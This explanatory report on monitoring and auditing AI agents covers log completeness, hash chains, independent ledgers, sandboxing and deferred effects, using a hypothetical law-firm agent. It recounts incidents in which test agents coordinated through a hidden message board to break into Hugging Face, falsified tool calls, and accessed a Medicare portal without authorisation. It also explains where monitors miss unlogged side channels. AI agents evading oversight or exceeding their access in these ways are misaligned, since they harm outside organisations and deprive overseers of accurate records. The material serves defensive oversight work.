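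Suppose the law firm's harness logged the time of each email but not the recipient. However long the log was, it would be impossible to determine from it whether the agent had followed the approval rule or any other rule about who may receive email. Later analysis cannot recover a missing field if nothing else in the log reveals it.

The proposition holds only if "required" means required to reach either verdict. For example, a rule might allow the agent to email only counsel, and only during office hours. A log without times cannot show that the agent followed this rule, but it can still show a violation, such as an email to a journalist.

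Such omissions occur in practice. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study that replayed existing agent logs through a monitor. The logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps. Without timestamps, a monitor cannot check even a daily limit unless somebody knows which day each log covers.

### How a hash chain works

A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and even a tiny change to the text produces a different one. A hash chain uses this to link the entries of a log. If eᵢ is the i-th entry, H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two texts, then the hash stored with that entry is

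hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ),

where h₀ is a fixed starting value. To verify the log, a program recomputes every hash from the beginning and compares the results with the stored ones.

Suppose the law firm's log has such a chain, and someone later changes the recipient in the fourth entry. The recomputed h₄ no longer matches the stored one. If the person also replaces h₄, the fifth entry's hash no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log. But anyone who can rewrite the whole log can recompute all the hashes, and the new chain will verify. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes an authorisation service for agents that addresses this by letting the operator store the newest hash in an external medium. A rewritten log would not match that copy.

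A signature adds evidence of who vouched for an entry. The signer creates it with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If the harness holds the secret key, it can sign a false entry as easily as a true one. *Auditable Agents* also points out that the guarantee begins at the moment of signing, so someone may have altered the entries in an old log before it was signed.

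A log's hash chain can pass verification even after much of the log's content has been erased. In *aiAuthZ*, the service erases the stored contents of old entries when their retention period ends. The chain remains valid because its hashes cover fingerprints of the contents rather than the contents themselves, but the log no longer holds a full record of those entries.

### Why verification misses an unwritten entry

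The law firm's fifth entry records the start of the script, and its sixth records the email to the unapproved address. The sixth hash is correctly computed from h₅ and the sixth entry. The script's write happened between the two entries but produced no entry of its own, so no hash depends on it. The log would have the same entries and hashes if the script had written nothing, so any verdict based on the log alone must be the same in both cases.

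Sequence numbers do not solve this either. *HANSARD* (2026) describes a design for recording groups of agents, with separately numbered recorders for model calls, tool calls, messages between agents, memory writes and delegation. The script's file write would pass through none of these recorders, so it would leave no gap in the numbers. *HANSARD* lists such unmediated channels as a remaining assumption.

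A log can also lose entries that a component tried to write. If the newest entries disappear, the rest form a shorter chain that still verifies. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, measured this in Oathpost, a service that decides whether an agent's tool calls may run. Oathpost normally waits until the database has saved a decision to disk before it answers. Shaw switched the database to a setting that confirms a save before the data is on disk, then crashed it in five runs. Seven decisions that clients had received were missing afterwards, at least one from each run, and every chain still verified. Shaw discovered the losses because the test clients had kept their own list of the answers they received.

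With the normal setting, Shaw ran 70 tests, most of them with a deliberate fault such as a crash, a full disk or a broken network connection. The clients sent 155,946 requests, and no decision that they received was missing from the chain. The chain also contained 287 decisions that never reached the client and 4,548 that arrived more than two seconds after the request, when Oathpost's own client software would have stopped waiting. An "allow" in the log therefore doesn't prove that the call ran. Shaw ran all the tests on one laptop and built both the service and the program that checked it. The tests cover only calls that go through Oathpost, so they measure whether the service loses entries, not whether an agent can act without creating one.

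### From "append-only" to "complete"

Protecting a log against tampering does not guarantee that it is complete, though it is easy to infer one from the other. In *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, Tuan and Sanyal (2026) describe a runtime monitor for a business platform called FAOS. The monitor reads an append-only, tamper-evident event store, from which they conclude that it has "a complete, trustworthy record of agent behavior".

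The store's append-only design supports trust in entries after they arrive, but it gives no reason to believe that every action produces an entry. Tuan and Sanyal also describe the store as recording all agent actions. It may well do so, but that claim needs evidence, and their experiments tested ways of generating test scenarios, not the store.

The difference affects the monitor's verdicts. One of the rules in the paper requires the agent to file a report whenever a transaction exceeds $10,000:

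□(amount > 10000 → ◇ file_ctr)

If a large transaction never reaches the store, the monitor has no reason to expect a report, and the missing report goes unnoticed.

Some designers acknowledge that their tamper-proof logs may be incomplete. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) presents a log protected by hash chains and a public blockchain. The design guarantees the integrity of events that reach the recorder, but not that all events reach it, and the paper explicitly lists completeness as a non-goal. Shah and Kathrotia propose hash-chained entries for every movement of data into and out of an agent's context and memory, but they name unlogged side channels as an open problem.

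### Hearsay: a second record outside the harness

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a hash chain exposes a false record. They added a hash chain to the log of the coding harness aider and made aider write false records in 28 runs. In 14 runs it omitted the model's reply, and in the other 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

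That result was certain in advance, since the harness computed its hashes over whatever it had written. A second record, called the ledger, was more informative. A separate process wrote it outside the harness, logging every message between the harness and the model, every process started and every file changed. Dai and colleagues compared the two records, counting anything found only in the ledger as an omission and anything found only in the harness's log as an invention or alteration. This comparison exposed all 28 false records.

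#### Harder tests

In those 28 runs, Dai and colleagues knew what was false. They also built a larger test from fourteen coding tasks and five harnesses, with agents running on models from three companies. They altered copies of the logs by removing, changing or adding one item, such as a model reply or tool output. They then tested whether the comparison could find the alteration in a log it had not been used on before.

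The comparison found 109 of the alterations in 115 altered logs, which covered five formats. It also flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered logs, mostly because the last tool output of a run never goes back to the model and so isn't in the ledger's record of messages. After Dai and colleagues added exceptions for such cases, it flagged one. Because they had written some of those exceptions after reading the logs, they fixed every rule before running a second test on 84 new runs with GPT-5.5. In that test, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of the 84 unaltered logs.

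Carefully reading the harness's log alone worked much less well. One language model noticed 49% of the alterations and wrongly suspected 5% of the unaltered logs. A panel of people noticed 37% and wrongly suspected 10%. Two models also had to say whether logs were faithful. One rejected 7 of the 14 logs with an omitted reply and 5 of 13 honest logs. The other rejected 8 of the 14 with an omitted reply and 11 of 14 honest logs, so neither model could tell the two types apart.

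#### Gaps that nobody planted

The ledger also exposed a fault in SWE-agent, a widely used harness that accepts only one tool call per turn. If the model sends more than one in a reply, the harness refuses the reply and prompts the model for a single call, but logs neither the reply nor the refusal. SWE-agent refused replies for this reason, or because it rejected a call's arguments, in 19 of its 28 runs with GPT-5.5. The refused calls never ran, so the log omits no effects, but it looks complete and would mislead an investigator who wants to know what the model attempted. Among 365 unaltered logs, Dai and colleagues found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all from SWE-agent.

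Few operators have anything like the ledger. Dai and colleagues used language models to examine the code of sixteen agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the framework. Three keep an append-only log that the framework itself writes, and the other thirteen keep no such log. A second model agreed on fifteen of the sixteen verdicts. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, found a similar imbalance in 63 public papers and documents about agents. Monitoring traces were clearly visible in 37, but only 4 clearly described an independent check on the agent's work. Their count covers what developers publish, and private systems may have more.

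#### Where the ledger has to stand

Another experiment shows why a record of messages is not enough. In 14 runs, Dai and colleagues set up a harness to change failed software test results to passes before they reached the model or the ledger's record of messages. The record therefore matched the false results the model received. But the ledger had separately logged the test process's exit code, a number that indicates success or failure. The exit codes exposed the change in all 11 runs where a test had failed, and produced no false alarms in 14 control runs.

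The ledger can be trusted only if its operator is honest, because the operator could rewrite it. For the runs with GPT-5.5, Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's copies of all 708 model calls, and every one matched the ledger exactly. This checks the record of messages, but the file changes can't be checked the same way because the provider has no copy of them.

One team ran all the tasks, and each lasted at most seven minutes. The alterations were to entries that the model and the tools had put into the log. The detection rates therefore describe how well the comparison finds a false account of the session. The share of a script's own effects that it would find is still unmeasured. The ledger logs file changes, so it would have contained the write outside the law firm's folder, but it doesn't log file reads, which matter for disclosure.

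### One claim in five states of evidence

Zhao and colleagues ask what an auditor can conclude from several logs with different writers. They invented their example for teaching and ran no agent. In it, a firm claims that "a person approves every external email" its document agent sends. To make the claim checkable, Zhao and colleagues narrow it to emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026. For each of these, an authorisation server must hold a permission, called a grant, that names the recipient and the attachment. A signed-in person must have approved the grant before the agent sent the email.

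The agent, the authorisation server and the mail gateway each write a log that is relevant to the claim. Every outgoing email must pass through the mail gateway.

| State | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| A | Only the agent's configuration, which includes an approval step | Claim undecidable |
| B | All three logs agree on one email, and its grant came first | This email followed the policy |
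| C | The gateway delivered an email, the agent logged a confirmation in its chat window, and the complete grant log has no grant for it | This email broke the policy, so the claim is contradicted |
| D | The agent's log names no grant for an email, and the server's log for that hour is lost | This email is undecidable |
| E | The agent's signed log verifies and lists three emails, but the gateway lists four from the agent's account | The fourth email is undecidable |

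The configuration in state A shows only what the agent could do. In state C, someone apparently clicked "confirm", but the agent's interface wrote that confirmation, and the policy requires a grant from the server. The finding that the server issued no grant depends on the server's log being complete. In state D that log is missing, so the server may have issued a grant even though the surviving records don't contain one. The auditor can still report the missing log separately as a record-keeping fault.

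State E includes the signed log. The signatures and hashes show that the three entries belong together, but they provide no information about a fourth email. The agent may have sent it by a route that bypasses its log, or the log may have dropped the entry. A person may also have used the same account, and the agent's log could then be complete. The server holds no grant for the email, but the auditor can't attribute a violation to the agent without knowing who sent it. A gateway that recorded which program sent each email would let the auditor determine whether the agent was responsible.

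#### What follows for coverage and integrity

Zhao and colleagues prove two results that explain state E, both using the fact that one record can fit two histories. The first, on coverage, applies when, whatever happened, the agent could have committed one more violation without changing any independent log. In that case, no sound rule can return "supported". A sound rule never returns "supported" for a false claim, but even if the claim is true, one more unrecorded violation would make it false and leave the logs the same, so the rule would still return "supported".

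The second result covers logs with added protection against tampering. Signatures, hash chains and outside copies of the newest hash all depend only on the entries that the audited party submitted, so an omitted violation doesn't change them. These protections can therefore never turn "undecidable" into "supported" when independent coverage is missing.

An auditor can contradict the claim with one genuine email and a complete log of grants that contains none for it, even if every other email is missing. Supporting the claim takes much more, because the auditor needs independent records in which any violating email would have appeared and must match each email in them to a grant. Without state C, the March claim would still have lacked support until somebody had matched every delivery to a grant.

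The proofs assume that the audited party may omit actions but never invents them, and that independent writers are accurate. The first assumption is fairly safe for violations, since few operators would invent evidence against themselves. It is less safe for entries that help the operator, such as an entry for a backup that copied nothing.

### Reconciling two records in both directions

Financial auditors have long separated these errors. They test occurrence, meaning that recorded transactions happened, and completeness, meaning that every transaction was recorded. To test completeness, they start from outside evidence, such as a supplier's confirmation, and look for the matching entry in the company's books. Zhao and colleagues apply the same procedure to agents:

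1. For each email in the agent's log, look for a matching delivery in the gateway's log. An entry without a match may describe an email that never went out.
2. For each delivery in the gateway's log, look for a matching entry in the agent's log. A delivery without a match may be an email that the agent's log omits.

In state E, the first step reveals no discrepancy, because each of the three logged emails has a matching delivery. Only the second step reveals the fourth email, which was not logged. An auditor who checked only the entries in the signed log would miss it.

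An auditor can match two records only by details that appear in both. Zhao and colleagues use the recipient, a fingerprint of the attachment and an identifier for each action. If the agent's log lacks the identifier, as in state D, the auditor may have to match by time and address, which is unreliable when the agent sends several similar emails within a minute.

Two records can also match in both directions when both omit the same effect, so what a match proves depends on the second record. If the law firm reconciled its tool-call log with the mail provider's log, they would match, because both contain the same two emails and the mail provider has no record of files. A comparison with a kernel recorder would find two file writes where the tool-call log has one. The firm therefore has to choose a second record that covers the effects its policy concerns, and show separately that none of those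 effects can occur without being recorded there.

### What the law and standards require

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow the "automatic recording of events (logs) over the lifetime of the system". An amendment of July 2026 postponed this duty. According to Zhao and colleagues, it now applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. Shaw adds that providers and deployers must keep the logs for at least six months. Whether these duties cover an agent depends on its use, and they may well not cover the law firm's document agent.

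The quoted duty requires the ability to record events, but does not explicitly require an independent record or a test of whether every event has an entry. Zhao and colleagues likewise point out that Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a particular claim, or who would write them. The six-month rule covers only entries that were written. A regulator could still argue that a log with systematic gaps fails to record events over the system's lifetime, but would need some evidence besides the log to show that the gaps exist.

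Two technical standards could fill in the details. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging for AI systems, has been at the final-draft stage since 28 August 2026. The European draft prEN 18229-1, also on logging, was still under approval on 29 September. Neither draft was available to Zhao and colleagues, so it is unclear whether either requires evidence that a log is complete.

A working-group draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet, covers identity management for agents. The draft is not legally binding, but it requires tamper-evident audit records. The minimum fields include the action that the agent requested but not arguments such as the recipient. A log with only these fields could not show whether the agent followed the law firm's approval rule, however well the firm protected the log.

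Shaw describes two other drafts that deal with completeness directly. The latest version of one, on audit trails for agents, adds signed statements that a log is complete. Such a statement identifies who is responsible if the log has gaps, but the signer can be mistaken about effects that never reached the log. According to the other draft, "no check of records can answer" whether an action is missing from the log.

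Zhao and colleagues recommend that future guidance require each deployment to name a second system to record each type of consequential action, such as a mail gateway for emails, and to reconcile the two records routinely. They would limit the second record to the fields needed for the decision and restrict who may read it and for how long, because a full copy of everything an agent handles would itself be a store of confidential data.

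## Effects on systems the overseer does not run

A law firm can install a second recorder on its own computers, but not on a court's. Suppose the document agent also files briefs through a court's website and pays the filing fee there. The firm can record the agent's request and the reply it receives. The filing, the charge and the notice to the other side happen on computers run by other people, who decide whether to record these events and who may read the record.

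The reply is only the court's report about its own system. Suppose the website displays "received" whether it has put the brief in the right case or the wrong one. The firm's records contain the same request and reply either way, so no monitor at the firm can tell which happened. The firm can still enforce a rule about requests, such as "file nothing that a lawyer has not approved", because its monitor can block the request. A rule about results, such as "every brief reaches the right case by the deadline", needs evidence from the court. The agent could look up the case afterwards, which would often show whether the rule was met, but the firm would still be relying on the court's website.

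### Holding a request and receiving an update

*One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) presents AgenticRV, a monitoring system for agents that separates what a monitor can hold back from what it can only observe. When an agent calls a remote tool through MCP, AgenticRV can hold the call until its monitors have responded, but it can only observe the result. With Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol through which one agent gives tasks to another, AgenticRV can hold the outgoing task, later messages and requests to cancel, but it can only observe status updates and finished work. Ferrando points out that receiving an update about a remote task gives no control over the remote agent.

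Suppose the document agent sends a confidential brief to a translation company's agent, which later reports that it has passed half of the text to a subcontractor. The firm's monitor has recorded a disclosure it could not block. It can let a cancellation request go out, but the translation company decides whether to comply, and the subcontractor still has the text. The firm could enforce a rule about the brief only before the first message was sent, so its monitor has to account for everything the recipient might do with the text before allowing that message.

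The updates also contain only what the translation company chooses to report. The monitor can use a task identifier to match the updates to the original request, but Ferrando notes that the identifier does not reveal the remote agent's internal steps or the order of events across all the systems involved.

Some model providers run tools themselves. When the model searches the web with such a tool, the provider's servers send the query, and the harness receives the results as part of the model's response. The harness never executes the call, so a monitor there cannot hold it. The monitor can only prevent the search in advance, by withholding the whole request to the model or leaving the search tool switched off. A kernel recorder or gateway at the firm cannot hold the call either, because it detects only the usual encrypted connection to the provider. If the query names a client, the disclosure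 happens between the provider and a search engine.

| Effect | What the firm can hold back | What the firm can only observe | Who could record the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filing on the court's website | The filing request | The reply | The court |
| Web search run by the model's provider | The whole request to the model | The search results in the response | The provider and the search engine |
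| Translation by another company's agent | The task, later messages and cancellation requests | Status updates and the finished translation | The translation company and its subcontractor |

The guarantee Ferrando proves, like the enforcement theorem of David and colleagues, depends on complete mediation, so it does not cover what the translation company's agent does on its own. In Ferrando's A2A test, AgenticRV forwarded a permitted message and stopped a forbidden one before it left. This shows that the monitor can control outgoing messages, but the connection was simulated, so the test does not show how a real remote agent would behave.

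### Effects that nobody can undo

If a monitor detects a forbidden file write too late, the firm can often restore the old file, but it cannot take a payment back out of the court's bank account. *Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host* (Jia, Zeng et al., 2026) describes a system in which an agent's work survives the failure of any one of its programs. The system guarantees recovery only for effects in a place that it alone can modify and can return to its earlier state. The guarantee does not cover a payment to an outsider, because the system can record the payment but cannot undo it.

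Jia and colleagues offer two ways to deal with such effects, withholding and compensation. Withholding delays the payment until the system has safely stored the state that led to it, so that if a program then crashes, the record contains the reason for the payment. Compensation adds a second effect that offsets the first, such as a refund. The resulting situation is equivalent to the earlier one only for an observer who ignores some differences. After a refund, the firm's balance is the same as before, but its statement has two extra entries and the court still has the brief. A refund may therefore satisfy a rule about total spending, but not one about who may receive the brief.

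Recovery can cause unwanted effects. When a program in this system fails, its replacement reads the record and repeats any call missing from it. In a test with 197 such failures, the system repeated 192 calls. The repeats did no harm because the tools acted only on a simulated world, but repeating a real payment could charge the firm twice. Jia and colleagues therefore allow automatic repetition only where repeating the call changes nothing, or where the call carries a key that ensures that a repeat leads to the same result. For the filing fee, the court's website would have to support such keys, which the firm also does not control.

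### Communication through a shared place

Suppose the firm represents two competitors and runs a separate agent for each. Nothing from one client's files may reach the other client's team, but both agents may use the firm's library of templates. The first agent reads its client's price list and saves a template that still contains one of the prices. The second agent uses that template to draft a letter.

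Each trace contains only permitted reads and writes. The first would be the same if nobody had opened the template, and the second if the price had come from a public brochure. Only the two traces together show how the price moved, so a monitor that checks one agent at a time cannot find the violation. It would also miss a breach if the limit of ten emails a day applied to the whole firm and two agents sent six each.

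A monitor with both traces could find the connection if the traces used the same name for the template and showed that the write came before the read. Ferrando tested how much monitors depend on such shared details, using a system in which one part recorded approvals and another sent reports through MCP. Each report needed an approval for its own incident. When the monitors had both records and every event carried an incident identifier, they stopped all six forbidden reports and allowed both permitted ones. Without the identifier, they let one forbidden report through because they treated an approval for incident A as also covering incident B. With only the MCP record, they had no approvals to check and blocked both permitted reports. Ferrando constructed these eight cases, so they illustrate the problem but do not measure how often it occurs.

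The firm can merge the traces of its own agents, but if agents share information through an outside service, the company that runs the service may have the only record of which accounts wrote and read there. Monitoring is even harder when agents use a place that nobody designed for communication, because the people who configure the monitor may not think of a write there as a message.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

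In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were supposed to work in isolation. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of them exchanged messages through a shared service inside OpenAI and about 700 took part in the attack.

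The dates below come from primary documents: OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What somebody learned or disclosed |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI observes an agent's message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after the shared service fails, but the leaders of the response do not know about the message board |
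| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses that an AI agent system broke in, without knowing which model it used |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI starts an investigation, with no apparent link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | The two companies compare findings and discover the link |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

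Hugging Face detected the intrusion from its own security data. In a later timeline, it reported about 17,600 recoverable actions spanning a little more than four days. From these records, Hugging Face could tell what had happened to its systems but not who was responsible. OpenAI had transcripts of the agents' runs, but its alert of 19 July concerned activity on its own infrastructure.

The two companies made the connection through details that their records shared. OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files they had preserved, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials after its own investigation. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that Hugging Face had begun containing the intrusion by the time the two teams made contact.

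#### Reconstructing the joint activity

OpenAI supplied METR's investigators with their two main sources: a copy of the main message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts, each covering a single agent's run. To reconstruct what the agents had done together, the investigators traced messages back to the agents that had written and read them.

The first set of about 285 transcripts came from a search for known signs of the intrusion. OpenAI later supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of them already in the first set, found by searching for use of the main message board. To test how complete the collection was, METR drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the action that wrote each one. METR concluded that the agents in its collection accounted for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. Most transcripts had small gaps, so the collection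 contained only a little over 90% of that activity.

These percentages describe one message board. The agents also communicated elsewhere, and a sample of the board's messages cannot show how much. METR's searches of the transcripts suggest that a small minority of the communication happened off the board, but the transcripts have gaps, so this evidence is imperfect. More than 7% of the transcripts also contained tool calls that agents had falsified, apparently as small tests. METR found no sign of larger falsifications but could not rule them out.

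### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reports that, according to the Australian government, the agent accessed both public and non-public files. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) compiles the later dates from OpenAI's account and press reports.

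OpenAI found the activity in mid-August while reviewing earlier training and evaluation runs, a review prompted by the Hugging Face incident. On 10 September, it emailed a public inbox of Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal. Staff checked that inbox once a day and read the email on 11 September. They notified the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cybersecurity and intelligence agency, on 15 September, and first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) also describes delays in Canberra, based on emails and text messages.

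The email arrived 84 days after the access. OpenAI found the activity after about two months and told the agency nearly four weeks later.

### Missing records, unread records and unreported findings

A better recorder would not have shortened either of those delays, because OpenAI already had enough material to discover the access in August. The two incidents involve three separate failures, each with a different remedy.

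Sometimes no record existed. Parts of METR's transcripts were missing, and Hugging Face could count only the actions it could recover. At the time of its first disclosure, Hugging Face also had no record of who operated the agents. Only more recording or another party's records can fill such gaps.

In other cases a record existed but nobody examined it in time. OpenAI has monitors that read a model's written reasoning and raise an alarm, but they did not run on the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring with knowledge of the incident.

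Examining a large record is hard even for people who know what to look for. Many of METR's transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments a model processes). The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models, and left much of the reading to AI agents. One of these agents missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, and METR could not rule out that the model had misrepresented some of what it read.

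The remaining failure was that people who had found something did not report it clearly or promptly. The observation from late May did not reach the leaders of the July response in a form that made its significance clear. If it had, they might have looked for a message board when they opened the security incident on 5 July. In the Medicare case, OpenAI told Services Australia only after weeks of further investigation, and the Signals Directorate heard of it several days later.

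Under the enforcement theorem, an unread transcript is no better than a missing one, because no monitor processed its contents before the effect took place. It is still much more useful to an investigator, who can consult it months later. The theorem does not cover the reporting of findings, so the affected organisation might learn nothing even if a monitor received every event and returned the right verdict.

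### Who could hold the missing record

A service receives every request an agent sends it, whichever route the agent uses, but the request may not identify the agent's operator. An operator could attach an identifier to each outgoing request and keep a private list of which run each identifier belongs to. The service would log the identifier, which would reveal nothing more about the operator's work, and the operator and the service's owner could match their records later. This works only for requests that pass through the point where the operator attaches the identifier, since a request without one could come from anyone.

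A small law firm is unlikely to get access to a court's server logs, which also contain other people's business. It could instead ask the court for a signed receipt that names the case, the document and the time, which would let the firm check its rule about filings without seeing the log. The firm can require such receipts in its contracts with a translation company or a model provider. A receipt would still come from the party whose work the firm wants to check, so the contract should also allow an outside auditor to inspect the underlying log in serious disputes.

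The Hugging Face investigation is one example of such an inspection. METR's investigators worked on OpenAI's premises with transcripts that OpenAI described as unredacted. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report and limited verbatim excerpts of the models' reasoning to thirty. METR stated that, apart from redactions noted in the report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. But the investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to request each dataset, so their independent judgement relied on evidence supplied by the company under investigation.

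The affected party has its own reasons to restrict access to its logs. Hugging Face first tried to analyse its log with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the attack data. It then ran an open-weight model, which anybody can download, on its own computers. This also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company.

Shi and DiFranzo argue that different people need different views of the same record. An auditor needs permissions, policy versions and past decisions. Someone affected by an agent's action may need only a description of the action, the authority claimed for it, the name of the responsible organisation and a way to get a mistake corrected. A full transcript could expose other people's data, while a short summary might omit the evidence needed to challenge a decision. Shi and DiFranzo therefore propose linking every view to the same action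 identifier and source record. Only one of the 63 papers and documents they examined clearly described how people could contest an agent's action.

Access matters only to people who know that something happened. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI wanted to finish its investigation before giving agencies a detailed account, and it later said that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. An early notice with just the date, the affected system and a contact person would be enough for the recipient to search its own logs and stop their routine deletion. If Services Australia had kept the portal's logs for only sixty days, those from 18 June would have been deleted before OpenAI's email arrived.

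EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that OpenAI's review found no evidence that the model had reached individual patient or client records. The strength of that finding depends on whether OpenAI's records would have shown such access. A complete access log from the portal's own server would provide an independent check.

A legal duty to notify does not guarantee prompt notice. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* cites an audit of 165 data breaches that Services Australia reported to the national privacy regulator over seven financial years. In 117 cases (71%), the agency reported the breach 50 or more days after becoming aware of it. A contract or law covering agents would need a deadline that starts when the operator first finds evidence of an effect on someone else's system, and a contact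 address that somebody monitors around the clock.

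## How a deployment can make the assumption true, and at what cost

Timely notices and access to other people's logs help an overseer after an effect has happened. To make the Effect Observability Assumption true, an operator has to limit what the agent can reach before then. Nobody can list every route by which an agent with a shell might write a file or send data, but an operator can block everything except a few routes that the monitor covers. The monitor then needs no events for the blocked routes, because no effect can happen through them.

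The law firm's monitor would have to refuse every script with free access to the disk, because such a script could write to any folder. If the firm instead runs scripts in an environment where they can write to only one folder, "writes in this folder" correctly describes what any script can do to the firm's files. The monitor can then allow even a script that nobody has read.

### Confinement

A sandbox is an environment that restricts what the programs inside it can do. For an agent, the operator usually restricts their access to the network, the file system and system calls. Programs can reach the network only through one gateway, which records each request and forwards the permitted ones. They can write only to certain folders. A kernel filter refuses system calls that the agent's work does not require, and programs started inside the sandbox inherit the filter.

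Cordon, the system by Chen and colleagues that checks a task's side effects together, contains a sandbox of this type. Each command can read the system files it needs, and can read and write a temporary copy of the working folder. The sandbox blocks network access by default. If a tool declares that it needs the network, Cordon starts a local proxy with a list of permitted hosts, and the proxy's records become events. When the command ends, Cordon lists every path that the command created, changed or deleted. In such a sandbox, the law firm's script could not have written its file outside the folder.

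Compiling the list of permitted hosts takes some work, because a web page on a client's server may load scripts and images from other companies' servers, and an agent that cannot reach them may be unable to test the page. David and colleagues suggest approving these extra hosts in advance under stricter rules, such as allowing only GET and HEAD requests and no passwords.

A sandbox restricts only the programs that run inside it. Codex's sandbox, as Bolin noted, covers the built-in shell tool but not the tools that users connect from other servers, so the operator still has to confine each connected tool separately or put a monitor in front of it. The operator also has to trust the sandbox and the gateway, so Anderson's requirement that people be able to analyse the mechanism applies to them too.

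Confinement does not replace the monitor either, because an agent can break a rule using only actions that the confinement allows. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, a cleanup command deleted many files inside the folder where the agent was allowed to work. A sandbox would have permitted every deletion. Cordon counted the deletions, found more than the policy allowed, and cancelled them all.

### Refusing what the monitor cannot describe

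*Versioned Transitive Dependency-Closure Binding and Operation-Time Effect Governance for Agent Skills* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) presents ClosureBound, a monitor designed for Agent Skills that denies operations that reach it in a form it cannot interpret. Agent Skills are packages of instructions and files that an agent loads for a particular kind of task.

ClosureBound places an adapter at each point where a protected effect can occur. The adapter translates the operation into a fixed description, which for a payment may include the payer, the payee, the amount and the currency. One payment limit therefore applies whether the agent pays through a payment tool, a shell command or a browser. ClosureBound denies any operation that is ambiguous or that the adapter does not support. General code may run only within a conservative limit on its effects. A gap in the event mapping then leads to a possibly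 unnecessary refusal instead of a missed violation.

ClosureBound also refuses operations whose software has changed since the user authorised them. In Zhu and Wang's example, a user authorises a Skill to make one payment, and the Skill relies on version 2.1 of a helper. An update to version 2.2 then changes the recipient. The Skill's own files and signature stay the same, so checking them would not reveal the change. ClosureBound computes a fingerprint of the Skill and everything it depends on, recomputes it just before the payment, and requires a new authorisation if the two differ. For a remote service, the fingerprint is only as reliable as the evidence the service provides, since a service can change while its web address stays the same.

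A monitor that refused every Skill with unresolved dependencies would probably refuse many of the 549 public Skills that Zhu and Wang examined, until somebody had worked out what those Skills use. Of the 526 that came with additional files, only 21 (4%) named every additional file in full. None of the 549 used a dedicated field to declare its dependencies, and 67 contained links that led outside their own folder.

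Zhu and Wang tested the design on a small model of the system and did not run agents on real tasks, so the rate of unnecessary refusals is unknown. A program explored 84,608 states of the model without finding a violation. Six versions with weakened checks each allowed a violation. The guarantees again assume that every protected effect passes through an adapter.

### Holding effects back until the monitor has checked them

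A monitor can rarely get a correct description of a script's effects in advance, because the easiest way to find out what the script does is to run it. Cordon runs the script but delays its effects. File changes go into what Chen and colleagues call shadow state, a separate version of the files that the agent can read and change. Messages and other outward actions go into an outbox. At the end of the task, Cordon has an accurate list of changes that have not yet reached the real files or any outside recipient. It checks them together, then either carries them out or discards them.

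In one test, an agent followed a setup note and ran a helper command that also changed a sensitive configuration file. Nothing in the tool call indicated this change, but Cordon found it in the shadow state and blocked it. Across the 45 workflows in that evaluation, the imitations of existing defences missed 26 violations and detected another five only after the effects had become permanent.

Chen and colleagues also measured the costs on these workflows. The times below include waiting for approvals.

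| Setting | Mean time per task | Model calls | Tokens | Approval requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without Cordon | 25.55 s | 162 | 1.89 million | 0 |
| Cordon, all requests approved | 31.35 s | 119 | 1.36 million | 45 |
| Cordon, risky requests rejected | 23.64 s | 125 | 1.42 million | 36 |
| Cordon, mixed decisions | 31.12 s | 127 | 1.45 million | 40 |

With Cordon, tasks took 23% longer when somebody approved every request and 7% less time when somebody rejected them. Every workflow contained a violation, and a rejection can end the task early, so the shorter time does not show that the checks add no time. Cordon's own work took up 22–23% of running time, excluding approval waits, which is a better measure of the overhead. Preparing a command also takes longer in a large working folder, because Cordon copies the folder first.

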